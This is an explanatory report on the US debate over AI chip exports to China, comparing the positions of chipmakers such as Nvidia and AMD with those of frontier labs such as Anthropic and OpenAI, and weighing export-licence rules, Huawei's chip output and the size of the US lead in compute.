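# How the AI industry divides over chip sales to China and the US lead in computing power

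## What are chipmakers and AI labs arguing about?

AI chips are processors built to train and run AI models. American companies design most of the best ones, and since October 2022 the US government has restricted their sale to China. American AI companies disagree about these restrictions. Nvidia, the largest designer of AI chips, has lobbied to keep selling to Chinese customers. Some frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable AI models, have lobbied for tighter limits, especially Anthropic, which makes Claude.

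Chipmakers profit from sales to China, as Khawam (2026) notes in *Congress Enters the Chip Wars*, while AI developers compete with Chinese firms that would benefit from the same hardware. Each camp also makes a national security argument. David Sacks, as White House AI adviser, argued that the United States is better off if Chinese AI runs on American chips than if China is pushed into building its own. Opponents reply that China's AI industry mainly lacks computing power, and that selling it chips gives up a US advantage.

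Both camps are arguing about compute, the processing power available for AI, measured as the number of chips weighted by how powerful each one is.

### From chip to model

Nvidia and its smaller rival AMD design chips and have them made in factories, mostly those of the Taiwanese company TSMC. These factories depend on machinery from American, Japanese and Dutch suppliers. The bank MUFG, in *AI Chart Weekly 12 12 Chip Wars* (2025), put the US share of the value added in designing logic chips at 73% in 2024, compared with 10% in chip manufacturing.

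Cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google buy most finished chips, install them in data centres and rent them out. AI labs are among the biggest renters. They need chips for training, when they build a model by running huge amounts of data through it, and for inference, when the finished model answers users. Some labs also buy their own chips. Elon Musk's xAI had about 230,000 Nvidia chips in its Colossus fleet by June 2025, according to *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), from the think tank Institute for Progress.

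A few firms do business at several points in this chain. Google designs its own AI chips, runs a cloud business and owns a frontier lab, Google DeepMind. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, McGuire estimated that Google would make around 3 million chips in 2025, with about a third of the total processing power of Nvidia's output that year. Such a company's interests are harder to infer from its business than Nvidia's or Anthropic's.

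Chip sales to China can affect how many chips AI labs can get, because Nvidia's older and newer chips compete for much of the same memory, production lines and packaging. The Institute for Progress argues that when supply is tight, making a chip for China means less output for American buyers.

### How an export licence works

An export control is a rule that forbids selling a product to certain countries or buyers without a government licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, sets the rules for AI chips and issues the licences. In a November 2026 press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, the bureau describes its job as both running an effective control system and promoting American technology leadership. Chipmakers and labs can each appeal to one of these two goals.

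Whether a chip needs a licence depends mainly on a measure that the regulations call total processing performance, or TPP. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, give the formula:

TPP = 2 × MAC_TOPS × b

MAC_TOPS is the chip's theoretical peak number of multiply-and-add steps per second, in trillions. The factor of 2 counts the multiplication and the addition separately, and b is the number of bits in each number the chip works on. For example, SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference* lists AMD's MI325X at 2,615 trillion operations a second with eight-bit numbers, and 2,615 × 8 gives a TPP of 20,920.

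A company that wants to export a controlled chip applies to BIS, which judges the application under a stated policy. Under a "presumption of denial", BIS turns down most applications automatically, according to the lawyer Loveless in *BIS Opens Door for Nvidia H200 & AMD MI325X Exports to China*. Under "case-by-case review", an application has a real chance. In January 2026 BIS moved a group of chips bound for China from the stricter policy to the looser one. To qualify, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. The TPP of AMD's MI325X is just 80 below the limit, so it looks as if BIS set the limits to fit existing chips.

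Under the looser policy, an independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips before export, and shipments from other countries still face a presumption of denial, according to Covington's *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026). Total exports of each chip to China may not exceed half of its US sales. The US government also collects 25% on the sales to China.

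BIS approved the export of 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, out of 3.4 million that firms had asked to send, Inquisitr reported in *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). The licence records are labelled "Approved, not shipped", EconoTimes noted in *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026), and nobody has said publicly how many chips arrived. Beijing can also stop an approved sale. In 2025, it told Chinese companies not to buy one of the chips that Washington had just allowed.

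### The H20, the H200 and Blackwell

Nvidia has repeatedly designed chips to stay under the American limits. The original October 2022 rule covered chips that had both a TPP of at least 4,800 and fast connections to other chips, so Nvidia sold China versions with slower connections. BIS banned those in 2023. Nvidia then offered the H20, a cut-down chip from its Hopper generation. The Trump administration stopped H20 sales in April 2025, allowed them again a few months later, and in December 2025 agreed to sales of the H200, the best Hopper chip. The newer Blackwell generation is still barred from sale to China. The figures below are from MUFG, and the B300 represents the top of the Blackwell line.

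| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | Memory (gigabytes) | Approximate price | Sale to China, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,400 | 4.0 | 96 | $10,000–13,000 | With a licence |
| H200 | 15,800 | 4.8 | 141 | $30,000 | Case-by-case review |
| B300 (Blackwell) | 60,000 | 8.0 | 288 | $50,000–55,000 | Not allowed |

Memory bandwidth is the speed at which data moves on and off the chip. It matters most for inference, or running models, while training depends more on processing performance. The H20 is therefore still useful for inference, even though it looks weak in the first column.

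The size of the gap between the H200 and the B300 depends on the number format used to measure it. The B300's high score comes from calculations with four-bit numbers, which the H200 cannot perform. SemiAnalysis' *B300 vs B200* lists the B300 at 4,500 trillion operations a second with eight-bit numbers. That is a TPP of 36,000, a little over twice the H200's. The Institute for Progress reported in December 2025 that most training did not yet use the four-bit format.

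Price also matters, since a buyer can make up for weaker chips by buying more. The institute estimates that a Chinese lab could match an American training supercomputer by using H200s and spending about 50% more. When it wrote, 18 of the world's 20 most powerful publicly documented AI chip clusters still ran mainly on Hopper chips. So limiting sales to chips "a generation behind" is a weaker restriction than it sounds, unless quantity is also limited.

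### Three ways China gets compute

Chinese companies can buy American chips under the licences described above. They also obtain some by smuggling, in numbers that analysts can only estimate.

Chinese companies can also rent chips abroad. For years the controls covered shipping chips to China but not using them remotely, so a Chinese company could lawfully train its models in a data centre in, say, Malaysia. In November 2026 BIS narrowed this route by requiring a seller to get a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as a combined TPP of 12 million, counted across linked sites. A data centre with about 760 H200s would reach it, and that is tiny compared with Colossus. Data centres that already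 serve such customers above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence.

The same rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Commerce Department sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. The rule came days after reports about Megaspeed, a Chinese company with a reported $12 billion in Nvidia chip deals. Some of those chips may have ended up in China, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026).

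China's remaining source of chips is its own industry. Huawei designs the leading Chinese AI chips, and the Shanghai company SMIC manufactures them with older equipment because the United States and its allies block sales of the best machines. Nvidia's H200 has about 32% more processing power than Huawei's Ascend 910C, the best Chinese chip at the end of 2025. Volume is the larger problem, since McGuire calculated that even if Huawei made 800,000 chips in 2025, twice the highest public estimate he accepted, their total computing power would be about 5% of that of Nvidia's output.

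These estimates are uncertain. The Commerce Department put Huawei's 2025 capacity at 200,000 chips, while outside analysts have gone as high as 800,000. Even the highest estimate leaves China with fewer chips than its labs want, so American decisions about which chips those labs can buy or rent strongly affect China's total computing power.

### Ratios, parity and caps

The compute ratio describes the balance between the two countries as total US compute divided by total Chinese compute. Phillips-Robins and Tan (2026), in *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China*, put it at roughly 10 to 1. The ratio covers everything each country has installed, so the quantity of chips counts as much as their quality, and a country can lead on one while trailing on the other.

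Washington currently influences the ratio of US to Chinese computing power on its own, through its export rules. A negotiated ratio is one that both governments would agree to keep. Parity is a ratio of 1 to 1. A domestic cap is a legal limit on how much compute firms inside a country may own or use. A government could use one to help meet a ratio it had agreed to.

Suppose the United States has 100 units of compute and China has 10, and the two governments agree on 5 to 1.

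- They can raise China's compute: the United States keeps 100 units and China goes up to 20.
- They can lower America's compute: China keeps 10 units and the United States comes down to 50.

The ratio is the same in both cases, but the consequences for companies are very different. In the first, China gets 10 more units, which Nvidia would like to supply, and American labs keep all their compute but face better-equipped competitors. In the second, no new Chinese market opens and American data centres lose half their compute, which hurts cloud companies and labs as well as the chipmakers that supply them. The difference is even larger at parity, which could mean 100 units each, or 10 each if American firms give up nine tenths of what they have. Knowing whether a company "supports a ratio" is therefore of little use without knowing how the governments would reach it.

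### Why the fight runs through the defence bill

BIS normally sets export rules, but it acts under laws that Congress writes, and Congress can overrule it. That would be difficult under a president who prefers to allow chip sales, because overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

Lawmakers who want tighter controls have therefore tried to attach them to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence policy law. Congress has passed one every year for more than half a century, and a president can't veto a single clause without rejecting the whole bill. In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), Darrell West of the Brookings Institution argues that Trump will have to sign almost anything in the bill because he wants more defence spending and money for the Iran war. Congress has used the NDAA to tighten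 export controls before. In the act for fiscal year 1999, it responded to worries about technology reaching China by moving control of commercial satellite exports from the Commerce Department to the State Department.

This route can fail because the House and Senate have to agree on a common text, and their negotiators can drop a clause at that stage. In 2025 they dropped the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers serve American customers before Chinese ones.

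Three more bills are now taking the same route. They would give Congress more control over chip exports, require location trackers on some chips and restrict sales of chipmaking equipment. On December 3, 2026, Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed from lawmakers to attach them, according to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*.

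Companies lobby on such measures in their own names and through trade associations, such as the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), which represents the chip industry, and the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), which has members from across the technology sector. Associations let a company oppose a rule without doing so publicly. The law firm Morrison Foerster, for example, advises clients worried about the November rule to consider raising their concerns with the government directly or through an association. An association's letter is therefore weak evidence of what any one member thinks, particularly where members' interests conflict.

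In these fights, companies have taken positions on whether to sell chips to China. They have had little reason to take one on a negotiated compute ratio between the two countries, because no such agreement is under negotiation. Their positions on sales may not predict how they would respond if the two governments agreed on a ratio. Nvidia wants to sell to China, but it might oppose a deal because it could lose far more sales at home than it gained there. A deal could also lock in much of the large American lead that Anthropic wants, which might lead Anthropic to support it.

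## Why does Nvidia want to sell AI chips to China, and do its reasons hold?

In the year to January 2025, Nvidia took in $25.0 billion from customers based in China, about 19% of its revenue. By the quarter ending in July 2026, the share had fallen to 8%, and only a small part of that came from AI chips sold under US licences. Nvidia wants this business back, and its executives argue that selling to China also benefits the United States by funding research, keeping Chinese developers on American technology, and slowing Huawei's growth.

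Nvidia's own accounts do little to support the claim about research. The claims about developers and Huawei are harder to judge, but Beijing's behaviour since 2025 counts against them.

### The chipmakers' case

Nvidia mostly left public arguments about policy to trade associations until January 2025, when the outgoing Biden administration capped AI chip sales to most of the world so that China couldn't get chips through third countries. Ned Finkle, Nvidia's head of government affairs, called the rule "misguided" and "sweeping overreach", and wrote that it would "only weaken America's global competitiveness" (Goldman, 2025, *Nvidia lashes out at Biden's last-minute export controls on AI chips*). The Semiconductor Industry Association also warned that the rule would hand markets to foreign competitors. The Trump administration stopped enforcing the rule in May 2025.

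In May 2025 Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, called the controls on chip sales to China a failure and said they had given Chinese companies more reason to develop their own chips.

Nvidia also argues that sales in China help pay for its research. Designing a chip costs the same whether Nvidia sells a thousand or a million of them, so if it loses those sales, it has less to spend on the next generation, and Huawei may have more.

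The argument about developers concerns CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming its chips. Most AI developers use tools that run on CUDA, so a company that switches to Huawei's chips has to rewrite and retest part of its code. The more people use CUDA, the more tools they write for it, and the harder it becomes for a rival to attract them. In its quarterly report for July 2026, Nvidia warned investors that open-source AI models could reduce demand for its products if developers mainly ran them on competitors' platforms. Alibaba and DeepSeek both release open models. If they designed those models around Huawei's chips, Huawei could gain customers outside China too.

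AMD has said less in public than Nvidia, but it has a similar interest. It took a charge of about $800 million in 2025 after Washington blocked the MI308, AMD's chip for the Chinese market. Both companies belong to the Information Technology Industry Council, which led a group of associations that wrote to congressional leaders in September 2026. The associations argued that foreign buyers would trust American technology less if the government even appeared to be taking more control of it, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026).

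Nvidia has also said that the Chinese military has not bought its chips, but it may not know where all of them end up. Feith (2026), a former Trump administration official who favours tighter controls, told the Senate Banking Committee in *AI and the American Dream* that Reuters had found two universities close to the Chinese military among Super Micro's customers. Super Micro, a server maker, is one of Nvidia's largest customers.

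### What China has been worth to Nvidia

The table below combines figures from Nvidia's July 2026 report and the *Segment Information* in its annual accounts. The figures for some periods are the difference between two published figures.

| Period | Average China revenue per quarter | Share of Nvidia's revenue | Restrictions at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feb 2023–Jan 2024 | $3.1 billion | 20% | BIS bans Nvidia's earlier China chips |
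| Feb 2024–Jan 2025 | $6.3 billion | 19% | H20 on sale |
| Feb–Apr 2025 | $9.7 billion | 22% | Washington stops H20 sales in April |
| May–Jul 2025 | $4.0 billion | 9% | H20 blocked |
| Aug 2025–Jan 2026 | $3.0 billion | 5% | H20 licensed, but Beijing discourages buyers |
| Feb–Apr 2026 | $4.6 billion | 6% | H200 licensed, but none received by April |
| May–Jul 2026 | $7.9 billion | 8% | First H200 sales |

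The 2023 ban did little lasting damage to Nvidia's sales, because the H20 replaced the banned chips and China revenue doubled the following year. The April 2025 ban hurt much more. China revenue fell by more than half in one quarter, and Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for H20s it could no longer sell and parts it had already agreed to buy. It later took a $0.4 billion charge on the H200, which also has buyers outside China.

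These figures are only a rough guide to how many AI chips went to China. Nvidia assigns revenue to the country where its direct customer has its headquarters, so a sale counts as Chinese if a Chinese manufacturer buys Nvidia parts and ships the finished servers to Europe, but not if a Taiwanese manufacturer buys the parts to build servers for Alibaba. The totals also include products other than AI chips, such as gaming cards.

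This matters for the rebound in the last row because Nvidia reported that Hopper chips sent to China made up less than 1% of its data-centre revenue in that quarter. That is less than $0.9 billion, so most of the $7.9 billion must have come from something else.

Nvidia's licensed sales to China then rose to $2.4 billion of Hopper products in the quarter to October 25, 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). That was about 2% of the $107.6 billion in data-centre revenue Nvidia reported for the quarter. At around $30,000 each, $2.4 billion would buy 80,000 H200s, less than a tenth of the chips that BIS had approved by May.

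Colette Kress, who became interim chief executive after Huang resigned in November 2026, announced these sales and said they had stopped. She did not explain why or say whether they would resume. Nvidia left the sales out of its forecast for the next quarter, as *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026) also reported.

Reuters found $3.2 billion in Chinese procurement records that cast doubt on Huang's claim that Nvidia's market share in China was zero (Duprey, 2026, *Jensen Huang Said Its China AI Business Was Dead*). A share of zero would have supported Nvidia's argument for selling there, because it would suggest that export controls had left the whole market to Huawei.

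Huang estimated in 2025 that China could be worth about $50 billion a year to Nvidia. That would add about 11% to the more than $460 billion a year Nvidia brings in at its latest quarterly pace, which alone seems enough to explain why it lobbies for access. But the estimate assumes that Nvidia could offer competitive chips and that Chinese companies could buy them freely, and neither is true today. Licensed sales are also less profitable than most of Nvidia's business, and Nvidia says it has been unable to pass any of Washington's 25% charge on to customers.

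### Does Nvidia need the money for research?

Nvidia spent about $7.1 billion, or 7.4% of its revenue, on research and development in the quarter to July 2026, and $19.7 billion on buying back its shares. In the next quarter it returned $28.1 billion to shareholders through buybacks and dividends, about three times its total operating expenses.

Nvidia's research spending also grew while it made few licensed sales of H20s or H200s to China, rising by roughly two thirds in a year from about $4.3 billion in the quarter to July 2025. Demand elsewhere more than made up for the lost sales. Nvidia's *Q227 Revenue by Market Platform Slides* show that data-centre revenue rose from $39.1 billion in the quarter when Washington stopped H20 sales to $89.0 billion in the quarter to July 2026.

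Some sales to China might not add to Nvidia's revenue. The company says it faces supply constraints, so a chip made for China may replace one it would have made for an American customer. This applies less to H200s that Nvidia has already made.

The argument would be stronger if the AI boom ended and Nvidia had to look for customers again. It may also be stronger for AMD, which is much smaller. But for now, Nvidia has far more money than it chooses to spend on research, and extra revenue from China would probably go mostly to shareholders.

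### How many chips can Huawei make?

Whether controls help Huawei depends partly on how many chips it can produce. The Commerce Department estimated that Huawei could produce 200,000 in 2025, while SemiAnalysis estimated about 800,000.

Much of the difference comes from what they counted. The Commerce Department estimated Huawei's production capacity, while SemiAnalysis included chips that Huawei could finish with stockpiled processors, which TSMC had made and an intermediary had obtained for Huawei. The higher number is therefore a better guide to how many chips Huawei could supply in 2025, and the lower one to how many it could keep making after the stockpile ran out. Counts can also be confusing because Huawei builds each Ascend 910C from two processors, so counting processors gives twice the number of finished chips.

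Feith cites the Institute for Progress's estimate that Huawei will produce the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 B300s in 2026, or 1% to 2% of the 6.89 million expected from the United States.

Huawei's output figures for 2026 look much lower than those for 2025 because they are weighted by processing power. An Ascend 910C has a TPP of about 12,000, so a B300 is equivalent to between three and five 910Cs, depending on the number format. The 2026 estimate is therefore equivalent to between 190,000 and 800,000 910Cs, almost the same range as the estimates for 2025.

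A high estimate of Huawei's chip output helps Nvidia by making Huawei look like a serious rival, and a low one helps people who want tighter controls. The two sides disagree less about the quality of Huawei's chips. Feith told senators that Nvidia's leading chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best, and that the gap could reach 17 times by 2027. Huawei's Ascend 950PR, released in 2026, still lags behind the H100, which Nvidia introduced in 2022.

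### Would Huawei sell less if Nvidia sold more?

Suppose Chinese companies want 300 units of compute and Huawei can make 100. If Washington blocks Nvidia, Huawei sells all 100 and the demand for the other 200 goes unmet. If Washington instead lets Nvidia sell 200, Huawei still sells its 100, and Chinese companies get three times as much compute. Nvidia takes sales from Huawei only if it sells more than 200 units and Beijing lets companies choose between the two.

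China seems to be far from that point. By the end of October 2026, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan on the mainland, about three times its price a year earlier, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). This price comes from a single unnamed source, and rising memory prices may explain some of the increase. But executives at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have said publicly that a lack of advanced chips is holding them back, which suggests that Huawei cannot yet fill the gap left by Nvidia.

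Nvidia has a better argument about the long run. A chip shortage lets Huawei charge more, and Huawei's customers have to learn its software. Huawei can then spend the profits on developing better chips, and fewer customers may need Nvidia by the time it is allowed back.

Feith replies that Beijing would build up its own chip industry anyway. China came to dominate or supply itself in high-speed rail, solar panels, batteries and drones, although the United States never imposed comparable export controls on them. He thinks looser controls would "subsidize" Chinese self-reliance. His examples show that China replaces foreign technology even without American controls, but controls could still speed up the process. It seems likely that losing access to Nvidia made Huawei's work more urgent.

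The disagreement then depends on what limits Huawei most. Blocking Nvidia's sales to China helps Huawei if its main constraint is a lack of money and customers. Extra revenue helps much less if the main constraint is machinery, because Huawei and its manufacturer SMIC cannot buy the best chipmaking machines at any price. The evidence favours machinery as the main constraint, since Huawei has had Beijing's support and a large, partly protected market for several years and, by McGuire's forecasts, is still falling further behind Nvidia.

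Controls have also done less to separate Chinese developers from CUDA than Nvidia implies. Feith cites an estimate that smugglers had brought the equivalent of about 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a plausible range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The 660,000 figure would be about a third of all the compute in China. Other Chinese companies rent Nvidia chips abroad. Developers in both groups still use Nvidia's software, so licensed sales would do more to reinforce that use than to win back developers who had stopped.

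Feith also questions whether Nvidia's market share is the right measure, because a Chinese cloud company that buys American chips can use them to compete with American cloud companies and AI labs around the world. Frontier labs that want tighter controls make much the same point.

### What Beijing did when Washington allowed sales

The argument that sales keep China dependent assumes that China will buy. Washington has tested this twice.

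In August 2025, the US government granted licences for Nvidia's H20 chip. Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying it, and Nvidia made only about $60 million from H20s under those licences. A few months earlier, Nvidia had been earning billions of dollars a quarter in China.

The H200 is a much better chip, and Chinese companies wanted it, but Beijing again restricted purchases. In July 2026, The Information reported that officials had told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek they could buy limited quantities for training models, perhaps fewer than 200,000 in total. Officials wanted them to prioritize Chinese chips for inference.

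According to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*, those two companies received the first chips. But most of the licensed chips had to stay in Hong Kong, which lacked the power to run them. AsiaOne reported that by November several large internet companies had each received about 10,000 H200s, while about 600,000 more were in Hong Kong awaiting Beijing's approval. At $30,000 each, those 600,000 chips would be worth $18 billion, far more than Nvidia has reported selling under licence. It is unclear who owns them.

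The chips in Hong Kong have about as much processing power as 800,000 Ascend 910Cs, the high estimate of what Huawei could supply in 2025. Beijing was therefore willing to leave the equivalent of roughly a year of Huawei's output in storage while Chinese companies were short of compute.

Nvidia told investors that demand for the H200 had "diminished", and has said that the licences attracted little interest. The high prices on the unofficial market suggest that the lack of interest comes more from the Chinese government than from Chinese companies.

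Feith gives several possible reasons for Beijing's reluctance. Some officials may want to force Chinese labs to use Huawei's chips. Others may be holding out for Blackwell, or see little need for the H200 while companies can get better chips through smuggling and foreign data centres. More than one of these explanations could be true, but the first fits especially well with the split between training and inference. Chinese companies can use Nvidia's chips for training, where they have no good alternative, and Huawei gets a protected market for inference.

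Such a policy weakens the dependence argument because it lets American chips ease China's worst shortage without taking many sales from Huawei. China becomes more dependent as Beijing lets in more chips, but Beijing can limit that dependence whenever it wants.

Nvidia could argue that Washington caused the problem by reversing its H20 ban within a few months, which gave Chinese officials good reason to treat Nvidia as an unreliable supplier. This is probably partly true. But it works better as a criticism of past policy than as an argument for selling now, because the current administration or the next could still change its mind after granting a new licence.

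One piece of evidence does support Nvidia. In October 2026, Reuters reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a weaker Nvidia product that complies with the export rules. At list price, the orders were worth more than $35 billion, compared with the $25.0 billion that Nvidia earned from all its Chinese customers in its best recent year. Some of the orders may not be delivered, and large buyers rarely pay list price. Still, if Beijing lets the cards in, Nvidia would keep a large place in China's AI industry without selling any more H200s, and would have much less need for new licences.

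### Why toolmakers want something different

The main companies that make chipmaking machines, ASML in the Netherlands, Tokyo Electron in Japan, and Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States, have different interests from Nvidia. They sell to chip factories, including Chinese ones, so they gain customers when China's chip industry grows, even if that industry competes with Nvidia. If Nvidia's main concern were to hold back Huawei, it would have reason to support strict controls on these machines. The machine makers may benefit when the US government blocks Nvidia's chips, because China then has more reason to build factories.

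Toolmakers also compete with one another. Feith says American companies still sell China large volumes of equipment, partly from their foreign sites, but Japanese and Dutch suppliers undercut them where US rules are stricter. An American toolmaker barred from a sale would therefore prefer that its foreign rivals be barred too.

One of the bills attached to the NDAA would press allied governments to match American controls, and would apply US rules to their companies' machines if they refused. Roll Call reported that the Dutch government has objected on behalf of ASML. The bill could remove an advantage that foreign toolmakers have over American ones, but American industry groups also oppose it because they say it would damage US diplomacy.

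## What do the frontier labs ask for, and how far do they agree?

Since early 2025, Anthropic has repeatedly asked the US government to tighten limits on China's access to AI chips. OpenAI asked for similar treatment of China in March 2025, but it wanted fewer limits on sales to other countries. Google and Microsoft, which run large cloud businesses, have worried more about what the rules cost American companies. Meta and Elon Musk's xAI seem to have taken no public position on chip sales to China.

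Anthropic has published the most detailed argument that the United States should stay ahead. The evidence supports its claim that compute drives progress in AI, but its claims about what a lead would achieve are much more speculative.

### What each lab has asked for

In January 2025 the Chinese lab DeepSeek released a model that came close to the best American ones at a lower cost. Some people took this as proof that export controls had failed. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that the controls mattered more than ever and that Washington should also ban exports of Nvidia's H20 chip to China. The Trump administration blocked those exports three months later.

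That April, Anthropic's *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) defended the Biden administration's rule limiting chip sales worldwide, which Nvidia had called "sweeping overreach". The rule put countries into three tiers, with few restrictions on close allies, caps on most other countries, and strict controls on China and other adversaries. Anthropic wanted to let middle-tier countries buy more chips if their governments signed agreements to prevent smuggling. Buyers in those countries could order up to 1,700 H100s, worth about $40 million, without a licence, and Anthropic wanted to lower that limit. It also wanted BIS to have more money for enforcement.

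Anthropic kept asking for more controls after the administration dropped the rule. In July 2025, its *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* praised much of the White House's new AI strategy but called strict export controls a crucial next step. In January 2026, a month after Trump agreed to H200 sales, Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that the United States should sell China no chips, chipmaking tools or data centres. He compared such sales to selling North Korea nuclear weapons and then boasting that Boeing had made the missile casings.

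Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from May, added foreign data centres that rent chips to Chinese labs to the list of gaps to close. Amodei's essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) proposed that democracies form a coalition whose members share chips and chipmaking machines freely and deny them to adversaries. Curi (2026), in *Anthropic breaks from major tech group over chips*, reported that by September Anthropic supported all three chip bills before Congress and was leaving the tech association ITI because ITI opposed them.

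OpenAI gave its fullest statement in a March 2025 submission to the White House by its head of global affairs, Lehane (2025). He wrote that the American lead over China "is not wide and is narrowing". He asked the government to promote "democratic AI", meaning AI built on principles such as free markets and limits on state surveillance. Under his proposal, China would remain under strict chip controls, which the government could extend to chips used for large-scale inference. That seems to describe the H20, which was still on sale at the time.

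OpenAI wanted to restrict China without giving up customers elsewhere. Lehane proposed tougher security rules for countries that had let controlled chips reach China, but he wanted to move many other countries into the top tier and remove their caps on compute. He described the world outside China and its few allies as the "total addressable market", a business term for everyone a company could sell to. Anthropic, by contrast, wanted to keep caps and check more orders.

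OpenAI later shifted its emphasis towards energy. In an October 2025 filing, it named chips, data, talent and energy as the resources the American lead depends on, and praised the government for making it easier to build power infrastructure (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI is also a member of ITI, though membership is weak evidence of its views on the three bills.

Google, which makes its own AI chips, warned in its 2025 submission to the White House against "disproportionate burdens on U.S. cloud service providers" and asked the government to consider how export rules affect American market share, according to Just Security. Google was mainly complaining about limits on data centres in third countries, so the submission doesn't show whether it wants Nvidia to sell chips to China.

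Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, made a similar complaint in February 2025. He urged the administration to lift the caps on friendly countries, arguing that they would push those countries towards Chinese suppliers. The next month, Semafor's *Anthropic looks to chip and energy strength to secure American AI dominance* described Anthropic's support for stronger chip controls as at odds with the positions of Microsoft and Nvidia.

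Meta and xAI both compete with Chinese labs and buy huge numbers of chips, so they could gain from tighter controls. They also depend on Nvidia for much of their supply, which may make them reluctant to oppose it. Musk may also be keeping quiet because his car company, Tesla, has a large factory in Shanghai. These explanations for the companies' silence are guesses, and neither company has confirmed them.

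| Lab | Chip sales to China | Smuggling | The US lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Ban the H20 (January 2025); sell no AI chips or chipmaking tools (January 2026) | More enforcement money and fewer licence-free orders (April 2025) | Aim for 12 to 24 months (May 2026) |
| OpenAI | Keep strict controls and perhaps widen them (March 2025) | Tougher rules for countries that let chips through (March 2025) | Sell more American AI to friendly countries (March 2025) |
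| Google | No detailed position | No detailed position | Protect American market share and cloud companies (2025) |
| Microsoft | Less favourable to controls than Anthropic (March 2025) | No detailed position | Lift caps on friendly countries (February 2025) |
| Meta | None known | None known | None known on compute |
| xAI | None known | None known | None known on compute |

Both sides of the chip dispute say they want American leadership. Axios' *Anthropic CEO's Hill blitz boosts China chip ban* reported that Senator Mike Rounds, after meeting Amodei in February 2026, said Amodei and Jensen Huang disagreed about sales to China but shared that goal. "American leadership" can mean leading in chip sales, in cloud computing or in the quality of AI models. Selling an H200 to Alibaba helps the US lead in chip sales but may hurt its position in cloud computing and model quality.

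### How much is a lead in compute worth?

Anthropic argues that democracies should lead in AI. It says that more compute produces better models and that export controls keep China short of compute. In its view, the resulting lead gives democracies bargaining power over China and time to slow down if AI becomes dangerous.

The first step rests on scaling laws, the finding that AI models improve fairly predictably as developers train them with more compute and data. Amodei gives a made-up example in which a model that costs $1 million to train solves 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model solves 40% and a $100 million model solves 60%.

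Developers also keep finding cheaper ways to train models. In early 2025 Amodei guessed that the cost of reaching a given level of ability was falling about fourfold a year, and he argued that this made DeepSeek's low costs unsurprising. American labs had trained comparable models about a year earlier, so he expected a fourfold saving. He thought DeepSeek's model was also worse, which would account for another twofold saving and make an eightfold saving normal. American labs could use the same methods with far more chips.

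Chinese labs may also get less out of each chip. Anthropic quotes an estimate by DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, that Chinese labs could need up to four times as much compute to match American results.

Amodei's figure allows a rough calculation of what a lead in compute is worth in time. Anthropic cites a study that expects the United States to have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector if Washington tightens its controls. Suppose the best American lab also has 11 times as much as its best Chinese rival. If training gets four times cheaper each year and the Chinese lab's compute stays the same, the Chinese lab can match today's American model after t years, where

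4^t = 11, so t = log 11 / log 4 ≈ 1.7 years, or about 21 months.

The wait is shorter if the Chinese lab also gets more chips. The research group Epoch AI estimated that after 2021 Chinese labs tripled their training compute each year, while American labs multiplied theirs by five. With compute tripling and costs falling fourfold, the Chinese lab's effective resources grow twelvefold a year:

12^t = 11, so t = log 11 / log 12 ≈ 0.97 years, or about 12 months.

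These results roughly match the 12 to 24 month lead that Anthropic thinks the United States could secure. The calculation is crude because Amodei's fourfold figure is a guess, some of the saving comes from better chips that China can't buy, and a Chinese lab may not learn of American methods straight away.

But it shows that the growth of China's compute matters at least as much as the current ratio. A 24-month lead would require a ratio of 16 to 1 if China's compute stopped growing, and 144 to 1 if it kept tripling every year.

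In May 2026, Anthropic estimated that the actual American lead was "at least several months". It blames the short lead on smuggled chips, rented chips and the copying of American models. These may all contribute, but the calculation suggests that even without them, a large advantage in compute would give the US a lead of only about a year.

### The argument over baby bumps and lobsters

The second step of the argument assumes that controls can keep large numbers of chips out of China. In *Securing America's compute advantage*, a post published on April 30, 2025, Anthropic warned of organized smuggling worth hundreds of millions of dollars and said that smugglers had hidden processors in prosthetic baby bumps and packed graphics chips with live lobsters.

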